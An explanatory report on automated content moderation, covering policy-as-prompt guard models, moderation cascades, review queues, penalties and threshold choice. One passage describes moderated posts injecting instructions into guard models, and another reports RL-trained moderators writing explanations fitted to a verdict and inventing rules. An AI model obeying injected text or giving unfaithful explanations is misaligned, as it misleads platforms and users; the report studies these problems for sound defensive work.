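Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced, and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can still study the tool. They caution that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. In tests on real posts, Perspective did poorly at finding hate speech but still beat academic classifiers.

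Classifiers remain useful because they are fast and inexpensive to run, and they can be very accurate when trained on enough good labels. Their main weakness is that a change of rule can make the old labels wrong. If a platform decides to allow slurs that a group has reclaimed, somebody has to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier.

### Giving a language model the rule

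OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed a way to avoid the relabelling. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the rule to label the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the rule and rewrite it, repeating the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI claimed that the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, and suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a smaller model for everyday work.

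The usual name for this approach is policy-as-prompt. One way to get a score from the model is to ask a yes-or-no question. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes how ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, does this. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible word a raw score. If "Yes, this breaks the policy" has the score y and "No" has the score n, the probability of a violation is

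e^y / (e^y + e^n)

and the system flags the content if this exceeds 0.5. A guard model that accepts a written policy can still be much better at some policies than others. ShieldGemma's training covered four categories of harm, and Meta's Llama Guard models are tied to their own fixed lists, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes in its comparison of existing safeguards.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model trained to apply policies that its users write. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download the weights and run them. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy against sharing cheats. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few examples near the boundary. The forum could define a cheat as software that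 gives a player an unfair advantage, forbid links to working cheats and allow complaints about cheaters. Given the post "Anyone else sick of aimbots in ranked matches?", the model should reason through the definitions and then return 0 for "no violation". It can also return the number of the rule it applied and a short explanation.

The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. It suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, perhaps a page of text, although the model can handle about 10,000. Accuracy drops a little with each extra policy in the prompt.

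The model was developed from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The tool was rewarded for reaching the same verdict as human experts. The results below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first column, an answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy in the prompt. The other columns use F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The system in the first section's table, with a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 80 percent, would have an F1 of 73 percent.

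| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, large | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, small | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss, large, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A score of 46.3 percent is better than it sounds, because a model that judged each of five policies in a prompt correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only 47 percent of the time if its mistakes were independent. The extra training added 14 points on this test but less than 3 on the two public sets. OpenAI's own test is probably more similar to the training tasks, so the public results are a safer guide to what a forum with its own rules would gain.

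OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model, which is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's internal version therefore usually runs only as a second stage. OpenAI also says the model's visible reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that are not in the policy.

Language models have another weakness that older classifiers lack, because they may follow instructions written in the post they are moderating. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in chat with user messages meant to make it say "access granted" against its instructions. The large version resisted 73 percent of the time and the small one 51 percent, both somewhat less often than the models they were built from. OpenAI didn't run this test on moderation tasks, but there the policy takes the place of the instructions and the post takes the place of the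 user's message, so a spammer has good reason to try the same attack.

### Training a model to follow whichever policy it gets

A model trained on thousands of examples of hate speech may label a post correctly based on what moderators usually remove, rather than on the policy. If a platform writes an unusual rule, the model may still apply the usual one.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a small model from learning to label content without using the policy text. They trained it on many policies that contradict one another. The same insult is labelled as a violation (1) under a strict policy and as allowed (0) under a permissive one, so the model can consistently get both right only by using the policy text.

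The team covered seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. In each, they began with a moderate policy and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they then made smaller changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate speech rule. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies in those areas, and they labelled the same posts under each policy.

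Labelling all this by hand would have taken too long, so the team had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the posts under both wordings, and people reviewed only the posts where the labels differed. These disagreements also showed which passages of the policy were ambiguous. The team revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

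The method saves a lot of work, but if SafetyKit makes the same mistake with both wordings, the labels agree, nobody looks at the post, and the wrong label becomes one of the "correct" answers.

The finished model, CoPE-A-9B, has 9 billion parameters, which the team puts at about 1 percent of the size of the largest models. It answers with a single 0 or 1, in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. The team tested it on posts and policy variants that it had kept out of training. These are the published F1 scores:

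| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, team's own set | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech, outside set (ETHOS) | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Toxicity, own set | 90% | 75% | – |
| Sexual content, own set | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm, own set | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment, own set | 73% | 30% | 52% |

The paper claims that CoPE is at least as accurate as frontier models in seven areas but gives figures for only five. CoPE's clear leads are all on datasets its own team built. On ETHOS, the only dataset in the table labelled by people outside the team, it ties with GPT-4o and is 2 points ahead of ShieldGemma. That is still impressive for a model that runs on one graphics card, as GPT-4o is much larger, though now old.

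In the harassment row, GPT-4o wrongly flagged nothing but found only 17 percent of the violations, which suggests that it was applying a narrower definition of harassment than the one in the written policy. Contradictory training is meant to prevent this failure. CoPE did much better, but harassment was still its weakest category, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the labels or the subject is the cause.

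The test policies were also new variants in familiar areas, so the results don't show how CoPE would handle a rule in a less familiar one, such as a ban on game cheats. An image benchmark, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), gives some reason for caution. It keeps an image fixed and changes the policy so that the right answer changes. One guard model, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, had an F1 of 62.5 on policy families that the benchmark also provides for training and 39.5 on held-out definitions. The second set may simply be harder, but a gap that large is a good reason to test a guard model on one's own rules before trusting it.

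Some of the hardest judgements were deliberately left out of CoPE's training. The training policies were in English, covered only text and avoided anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

### What Meta learned from rewarding right answers

Expert labels are scarce even at Meta. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, that training expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and that those reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. The team therefore looked for a way to train a moderation model on very few examples, using small open models from the Qwen family and data from three of Meta's real moderation tasks.

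The prompt contains the policy, the post and details of the account, such as its biography and number of followers. The model reasons step by step and gives a verdict. During training it answers each prompt several times, and each answer earns a reward R. The system then computes

advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

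This helps to explain why, in the paper, training on just 61 posts gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set of 677. The 61 were the posts on which an untrained model's repeated answers disagreed. More broadly, reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched ordinary training on labels with tens of thousands.

Rewarding only the final verdict shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost meaningless. Measured factual errors fell, but mainly because the shorter explanations made fewer claims. The team also found that the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the expected verdict instead of working from the post. A platform that shows users such an explanation may be giving them a plausible account that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

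To fix this, the team rewarded four things equally: the right verdict, the right format, a reasonable length, and reasoning that another model or a person had checked against a list of criteria. On one task this raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. Precision was still only 0.54 for both, so almost half the flags were wrong. The confidence intervals are wide, and a different experiment on the same task produced the much higher figures above, so the set-up evidently matters a lot.

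Reasoning also makes the model's probability score less useful. The reasoning has already reached a conclusion by the time the model writes its verdict, so the probability comes out close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline post. This makes it hard for a platform to remove only the clearest cases. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging their probabilities helped a little. On another task, the team asked the model for a first verdict, then asked it specific questions about the evidence, then asked for a final verdict. At a precision of 90 percent, the share of violations it could catch rose from 5 to 59 percent.

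### Can a platform change a rule by editing text?

Chakrabarti and colleagues say their approach turns a machine learning task into a policy writing task. This has strong practical advantages. When a new scam appears, a platform can add a sentence to its policy that afternoon and test the wording on last week's posts before banning anyone under it. Volunteers who run a small forum can use their own rules, where previously they would have needed a general toxicity score built for other users.

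Most of the people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, CoPE's lead authors, work at Zentropi, which offers content-labelling tools. Willner previously led trust and safety at OpenAI, whose 2023 proposal thanks him and invites readers to try the method through the company's paid service. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, supported the CoPE project in kind and helped to test gpt-oss-safeguard. However, CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can check the claims.

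In January 2024, before CoPE, Willner and Chakrabarti wrote in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that labelling with general-purpose models could be "quite brittle". The order of categories in a policy changed the results, because a model tended to put a post in the first category that fitted. Policies with headings and bold type usually worked better than unformatted ones.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at Spotify tested how the wording and format of a policy affect a model's accuracy. They used 2,115 moderator-labelled text descriptions drawn from users' playlist requests, and gave GPT-4o-mini the same policies in six versions: the original, one with different punctuation, one with headings and bullet points, a concise one, a wordy one and one in simple language for human labellers. The model was most accurate with the headings and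 bullet points and least accurate with the wordy version. Switching between plain text and formats such as JSON also changed its accuracy.

The repunctuated policy and the concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but they gave different verdicts on some of the same texts. If each version is wrong on about 445 texts, they could be wrong on the same ones or disagree on as many as 890. A platform that changed the punctuation in its policy would see no change in accuracy on its dashboard, while some users would lose posts that had been acceptable the day before.

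GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and newer ones are probably less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Palla and colleagues found less sensitivity in larger models from several companies, but some remained even in the most capable ones they tried. In one comparison, accuracy on hate speech differed by about five points between two versions with almost the same overall average. Two equally accurate trained classifiers can also disagree about particular posts because of a random choice made in training. But people retrain classifiers deliberately, whereas even fixing a typo changes a policy prompt. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

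An edit can also fail because the model doesn't fully follow it. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tests for this with two opposite hate speech rules. One removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people, and allows slurs used without that intent. The other removes any post containing a slur and requires removal when in doubt. Many posts should therefore stay up under the first rule but be removed under the second. A chatbot whose safety training has made it more likely to flag slurs may remove these posts under both.

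Some researchers would rather edit examples than instructions. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a system that keeps a library of decided cases, finds the ones most similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote of their labels. Moderators change the policy by changing the cases, without altering the underlying models. This avoids having to adjust the punctuation of a prompt, but somebody still has to decide the cases, and a new kind of post may have no close precedent. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the broader objection that communities work out what their rules mean through discussion and appeals, which a prompt can't do for them.

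However a platform changes a rule, it has to test whether the software applies the new version. The test requires posts that people have labelled under the new rule, including many that only just break or only just comply with it. OpenAI's 2023 method began with such a set. At the pace Liu and colleagues describe, expert reviewers who already know the policy take about a week to produce a few hundred labels. Editing the rule takes minutes, so a platform in a hurry will be tempted to skip the test.

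## How are detectors, human reviewers and penalties combined?

Large platforms arrange their detectors in a cascade. Checks that need little compute, such as hash matching and small classifiers, run on every post and clear most of them. A language model processes the posts that still look suspicious, and human reviewers decide the cases it can't resolve. The platform then chooses what to do about the post and the account behind it.

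Platforms use this arrangement because of the volume of posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer. Kath and colleagues report that large language models are too slow and expensive to run on everything, so platforms tend to save them for grey areas such as sarcasm.

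*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok built to moderate videos. The first stage, the router, uses "seed videos" that represent known kinds of violation. It converts each new video into a list of numbers describing its content, compares that list with the seeds' lists, and sends only videos that resemble a seed to a language model that can process images. This filters out 97.5 percent of the traffic, and the cascade needs 1.5 percent of the computing that the language model would need to check everything. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased the volume of automatic action by 41 percent. When a new trend appears, staff can add a seed without retraining the router.

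### Ten million posts a day

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that 1 percent of posts, or 100,000 a day, break a rule. The small classifier costs $10 per million posts and the language model $1 per thousand. A reviewer spends 45 seconds on each post and costs $20 an hour.

| Stage | Posts checked | Cleared | Removed | Passed on | Daily cost | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
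| Small classifier | 10,000,000 | 9,500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | $100 | 0 |
| Language model | 500,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | $500 | 0 |
| People | 40,000 | 13,000 | 27,000 | 0 | $10,000 | 500 |

Human reviewers see 0.4 percent of the posts and account for 94 percent of the $10,600 daily cost. If each reviewer spends six hours per shift reviewing posts, the platform needs about 83 reviewers a day. Without software, it would need nearly 21,000, costing $2.5 million a day.

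The cost depends mostly on how many posts the language model passes to human reviewers. Doubling that number adds $10,000 a day, while doubling the price of the language model adds $500. A company that wants to save money will therefore look first at the human stage. For video, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about 65 cents a video for professional reviewers and 2 cents for one of the two most accurate AI models.

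### Misses accumulate

Suppose the small classifier passes on 95 percent of the violations, and the language model catches 90 percent of those, either by removing the post or by sending it to a person. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

or 85.5 percent. Of the 100,000 violations, the classifier clears 5,000 and the language model clears another 9,500. Better reviewers can't recover these posts because they never see them, unless a user reports one. Reviewers also miss some themselves. If 28,000 violations reach them and they recognise 95 percent, another 1,400 stay up and the system's recall falls to 84.1 percent.

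The multiplication is valid only if the 90 percent was measured on posts that the first stage passed on. If a company tests each stage separately on all violations, the combined figure could be from 85 to 90 percent, depending on how often the two stages miss the same posts.

Wang and colleagues tested TikTok's language model on 50,000 videos drawn from the router's output. The model's best F1 was 61 percent, compared with 37 percent for an older type of classifier. This is a fair test of the second stage, but it doesn't measure how many violations the router had already discarded. They acknowledge that using the router risks missing violations.

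### Which posts reach a person, and in what order

Many platforms use two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one and leaves up those below the lower one, and people review the rest.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) also ask why the software is unsure. Their language model can answer "yes", "no", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the rule is inconclusive". A second, much simpler program uses that answer and the model's confidence to estimate whether the verdict is right. Posts with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, who may be able to work out what a blurred clip shows. Gaps in the rule go to policy writers, since a reviewer could only guess.

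Human review is worth paying for when

chance that the software is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

The paper's experiments treated a review as about 64 percent as bad as a mistake. By this rule, a person should see a post only if the software has at least a 64 percent chance of being wrong. But the paper's own formula counts a missed mistake as a loss and an avoided one as a gain, which halves the threshold to 32 percent.

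Both figures depend on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake cost 20 times as much as a review, people should review every post that the software has more than a 5 percent chance of getting wrong. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost from the business a company loses when errors drive customers away. This is a natural choice, since most of them work at Zefr, which classifies content for advertisers, but it leaves out the harm to someone whom a post threatens or to an activist whose evidence is removed.

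The order of queued posts matters because they usually keep gathering views while they wait. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three ranking rules that platforms use. Three invented posts show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Post | Chance of violation | Views in the last hour | Predicted further views |
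|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 500 |
| B | 30% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 10% | 1,000 | 50,000 |

A platform that ranks posts by the chance of violation reviews post A first. If it multiplies that chance by recent views, post B comes first with a score of 600. If it multiplies it by predicted views instead, post C comes first with a score of 5,000.

The prediction for C is an average. Perhaps the post will probably fade but has a small chance of reaching millions. Reviewers can afford to wait and see, so Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, propose a cap on predicted views:

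priority = chance of violation × (recent views + predicted further views, up to a cap)

With a cap of 5,000, B scores 1,500, C at most 600 and A 540. In simulations that combined real YouTube view histories with invented violation probabilities, this rule needed 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours than existing rules to prevent the same number of violating views.

Under all of these rules, a view of a spam post counts as much as a view of a beheading. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of review queues, instead groups posts by severity and type, then chooses a group and a post within it.

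Ranking posts by the chance of violation can also waste reviewers' time on posts that the software can classify with near certainty. Lykouris and Weng would send reviewers the posts where a human verdict is most likely to change the outcome. These are often borderline posts, but they can also come from a category that varies a lot, such as posts containing a slang phrase that is usually a joke but occasionally a threat. The number of posts sent for review should also depend on how busy reviewers are, because a fixed rule creates long delays on some days and leaves reviewers idle on others.

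Platforms can save more time by grouping near-identical posts and applying one decision to the whole group, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes, but a wrong decision then affects every post in the group.

### How the system can repeat its mistakes

Reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version of the software. Since the software also selects what reviewers see, its errors can persist after retraining. For example, if users invent a coded insult and the classifier gives it a low score, no reviewer sees or labels it, and the next version misses it too. Similarly, if the software gives a harmless phrase a high score and automatically removes it, the mistake may be discovered only when an author appeals.

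Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, reports that Sony's PlayStation classifiers, trained on past moderation cases, flagged messages celebrating minority groups, much as Perspective once flagged "I am a gay man". Sony used language models to write a more balanced set of examples, which reduced the false positives without a matching rise in missed violations.

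As with Anthropic's self-assessment, people could look for blind spots by checking a random sample that includes items the software cleared, but this takes a lot of work. In the example above, checking 800 random posts would take 10 of the 500 reviewer hours. About eight of them would break a rule, and the two software stages would have missed only about one of those eight.

Lykouris and Weng suggest a more selective algorithm, which sends a post to the front of the queue if labelling it would greatly reduce uncertainty about similar posts, and keeps at most one such post waiting at a time. The algorithm did well in their simulations. It depends on the software detecting when its predictions about a kind of post are uncertain, which is difficult when a new insult looks like ordinary conversation.

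Staff cuts could make the problem worse. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, while steadily cutting its number of moderators. A model can learn Meta's past practice from old decisions, but someone still has to label new scams and slang.

### From a verdict to a penalty

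The mildest action is a label or a warning screen. A platform can also show the post to fewer people, stop it earning advertising money or remove it. In order of severity, it can also warn the account holder, temporarily remove features such as live-streaming, suspend the account or close it permanently. The most serious step is a report to the police, which Article 18 of the DSA requires when a host becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

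Platforms should not choose among these actions by a detector's score alone, because the score estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, not how much harm the post could do or what its author deserves. A photograph of a birth might score 98 percent for nudity, while a death threat that scores 60 percent needs urgent human review.

A verdict that justifies a mild action can also be far too weak to justify a severe one. Suppose 2,500 of the language model's 60,000 daily removals in the example are mistakes. The platform could repair much of the damage by restoring those posts. But if each removal also closed an account, the platform could wrongly expel up to 2,500 people a day, some of whom might lose years of photographs or their income.

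Penalizing users only after repeated violations makes wrongful penalties less likely, but the benefit is limited because mistakes cluster. If one removal in 24 is a mistake and mistakes were independent, the chance that three removals are all wrong would be about 1 in 14,000. But software that misreads someone's dialect will probably misread it again, and a person who documents a war may post similar footage every day, so the same mistake can account for all three strikes.

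The law also separates the two decisions. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. They must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the person posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent. Most of that information comes from the account's history, which a detector that analyzes a single post doesn't have.

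### Reviewers and their replacement

Lynda Ouazar moderated content at TikTok for three years. In Elton's article, she lists what moderators see, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and "pornography, and lots of it". *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* mentions protections employers can provide, such as counsellors, group therapy and screening of applicants. Bernard describes the contract workers who do much of this work as overburdened and often exploited.

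Many of these jobs are now disappearing. The table shows cuts at TikTok. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) is the source for the European figures, and *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) is the source for the American one.

| Date | Place | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Netherlands | 300 |
| Summer 2025 | Germany | 150 |
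| August 2025 | London | 300 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Ireland | 667 |
| October 2026 | Nashville | 250 |

The Irish plan covered 40 percent of TikTok's staff in the country, mainly in trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces the rules. TikTok will also create 320 jobs there, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports further cuts in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Israel reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work to cheaper countries, so AI hasn't replaced all of these workers.

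Meta has given fewer job figures, but its plans may be larger. It aims to cut more than 90 percent of some kinds of human review by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). 凤凰网科技 says the shift, which includes advertisements, could save billions of dollars a year.

Meta argues that software is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to scams whose tactics keep changing. It says its newer systems stop 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also says they work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with earlier coverage of about 80 languages. Meta promises to deploy them only where they consistently beat its current methods.

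Automation can also spare people some of the worst material. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes taking about an hour to build a detector for requests to undress real people, using Zentropi's tools. An AI agent collected example requests so that Willner didn't have to read them. The detector did well on those examples, but Willner had not tried it on a second set.

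Reviewers answer that people catch what software misses. Ouazar calls moderators the "front line" and says they protect the public. Data-CWU, a union for technology workers in Ireland, objects that TikTok's cuts also threaten policy writers, local-language experts, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism. The objection is strong because a cascade depends on these people for its policies and hardest decisions. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* adds that the consequences will be worst for communities in the Global South, where Meta's moderation was already understaffed and its past failures let online abuse turn into offline persecution.

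Elton reports that automated systems made more than 97 percent of TikTok's 188 million video removals in the second quarter of 2026. This does little to settle the argument, because people still made up to 5.6 million removals, or about 62,000 a day, and these may well include many of the hardest cases. Like Facebook's 99 percent figure for terrorist content, the 97 percent figure also doesn't measure accuracy.

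In Levi and colleagues' test on 1,500 videos, professional reviewers had an F1 score of 98 percent, against 91 percent for the best models. Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the violations as the reviewers did, but 16 percent of its flags were wrong, compared with 2 percent of theirs. All six models tested mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for drug content.

The models are old, and the comparison favours the human reviewers because their own team supplied the correct answers. It covers categories that matter to advertisers, such as alcohol and children's content. The authors work at Zefr, which has a commercial interest in moderation technology. Still, the comparison suggests using a model to find possible violations and people to check them before a serious penalty.

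Newer models still had trouble with context in late 2025. Bernard reports that in tests by Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, language models failed to tell hateful speech from posts arguing against it in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced false positives, so better software may fix much of this problem.

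None of these tests measures what happens on a platform after its reviewers leave. The nearest example is X, which cut much of its trust and safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. APC cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that found a 58 percent rise in derogatory terms for gay men and a 62 percent rise in those for transgender people. But Musk also let suspended accounts return, so the loss of staff may explain only part of the increase.

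## How is the balance between over-blocking and under-blocking set?

Someone has to choose a threshold, the classifier score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted content, and raising it does the opposite. The best setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and people disagree about that.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, F the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a miss, or false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the better choice when

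pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the platform should act when

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a deleted post.

The owners of a forum that bans insults might consider wrongly deleting a comment three times as bad as leaving up a mild insult. The threshold for deletion is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent, so a comment that is 60 percent likely to be an insult stays up.

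Suppose a chatbot is asked a question that could help someone build a biological weapon, and its owner considers a miss 100,000 times as bad as refusing a student. The threshold is then 1 / 100,001, or about 0.001 percent. If one in 10,000 people asking the question (0.01 percent) wanted a weapon, the chatbot should refuse everyone who asks it. Having a weaker model answer instead of refusing reduces F and so lowers the threshold further.

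The same rule can be used to infer from a platform's threshold how it weighs the two mistakes. A platform that removes posts only at 95 percent confidence or higher treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss. A platform with a threshold of 50 percent, the default in many guard models, treats them as equally bad. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.5 the "natural" boundary and uses it for every task, from detecting hate speech to detecting attempts to trick a chatbot. That choice makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad, which is unlikely to be true for every task.

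All this requires the score to be a reliable probability, meaning that about 80 percent of the posts that score 80 percent should break the rule. Perspective's scores failed this test on ordinary forums, as an earlier section showed. A company can correct its scores with a labelled sample of its own traffic. It also needs more than one threshold, because missing a violation does more harm when the post has a large or vulnerable audience.

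### Who decides what a mistake costs

The company running the system usually sets the balance between over-blocking and under-blocking. Its executives and policy staff may debate the harms of each, or an engineer may leave the threshold at 0.5 without any debate.

People disagree about how serious each error is because over-blocking harms the author of a deleted post, while under-blocking harms the target of a threat. Both errors hurt the company only indirectly, through departing users, nervous advertisers and regulators. Even a company that looked beyond its own losses would have to weigh the harm to a silenced activist against the harm to a harassed teenager, and no dataset can determine how much each should count.

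### What happens when violations are rare

Most content breaks no rule, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can make a great many mistakes. Suppose that 0.1 percent of 10 million posts are violations. That is 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 permitted posts. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, the system removes

- 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 posts correctly
- 0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900 posts wrongly

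If a system removes 108,900 posts and only 9,000 of them break the rules, its precision is about 8 percent, so roughly eleven out of twelve removals are mistakes. If its false-positive rate were 0.01 percent and it still caught the same 9,000 posts, it would wrongly remove only 999 posts and its precision would be about 90 percent.

The table shows how precision depends on prevalence, the share of content that breaks the rule, when recall stays at 90 percent.

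| Prevalence | Precision, 1% false-positive rate | Precision, 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 47% |

The lower rows are realistic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent. Deliberate attempts to get weapons instructions from a chatbot are presumably much rarer.

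A reliable probability already accounts for how rare violations are. If a post has a 75 percent chance of breaking the rule, three out of four such posts are violations, however rare violations are overall. When violations are rarer, fewer posts reach the threshold, which lowers recall rather than precision. The large number of wrongful removals comes from choosing a threshold on a test set that is half violations and then using it on live traffic, where violations are much rarer.

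Cascades help here because they send the language model a higher share of rule-breaking posts. In the previous section's example, 19 percent of the posts that reached the model broke a rule, compared with 1 percent of all posts. But the permitted posts that reach the model are the confusing ones, so it will misjudge them more often than it would a random post.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

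The next table shows invented figures for a platform with 20,000 violations, of which 4,100 score below 70 percent and so don't appear.

| Score | Posts | Violations | Permitted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 80–90% | 4,000 | 3,400 | 600 |
| 70–80% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 70 percent, the platform removes 18,000 posts, 2,100 of them wrongly. Raising the threshold to 90 percent avoids 1,600 of these wrongful removals but leaves up another 6,400 violations. Precision rises from 88 to 95 percent, and recall falls from about 80 percent to under 50. The platform misses four more violations for each wrongful removal it avoids, so the change makes sense only if a wrongful removal is at least four times as bad as a miss.

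Overall precision can obscure this trade-off. At the lower threshold, 88 percent of all removals were correct, but only 75 percent of removals in the lowest band were. A company choosing a threshold should therefore check precision among the posts near it rather than rely on the average.

Improving the classifier can reduce over-blocking and under-blocking at the same time, because a better classifier gives violations higher scores and permitted posts lower ones. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, did less of both than its predecessor.

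One way to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted item. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English that scored 0.985 on the team's own Russian prompts but 0.888 on Aegis 2.0, an English dataset. No threshold could close that gap, because the model ranked the English text less well. Searching for a better threshold across three test sets improved the model's average accuracy measure by less than 0.001.

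Better training data helped more than changing the threshold. In one early round, changing the threshold achieved nothing useful, but a new mix of examples then cut the false-positive rate on harmless English text from 59 to 15 percent. Oblakov and colleagues don't give the miss rate for that comparison, so it doesn't prove that both error rates fell.

Retraining can also trade one kind of error for the other. A later round, meant to reduce over-blocking, cut false positives on a difficult set of harmless prompts from 61 to 20 percent, but raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the model missed from 9.7 to 11.6 percent. The team rejected the retrained model. A company with few determined attackers and many customers annoyed by over-blocking might well have kept it.

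### How guard models score in 2026

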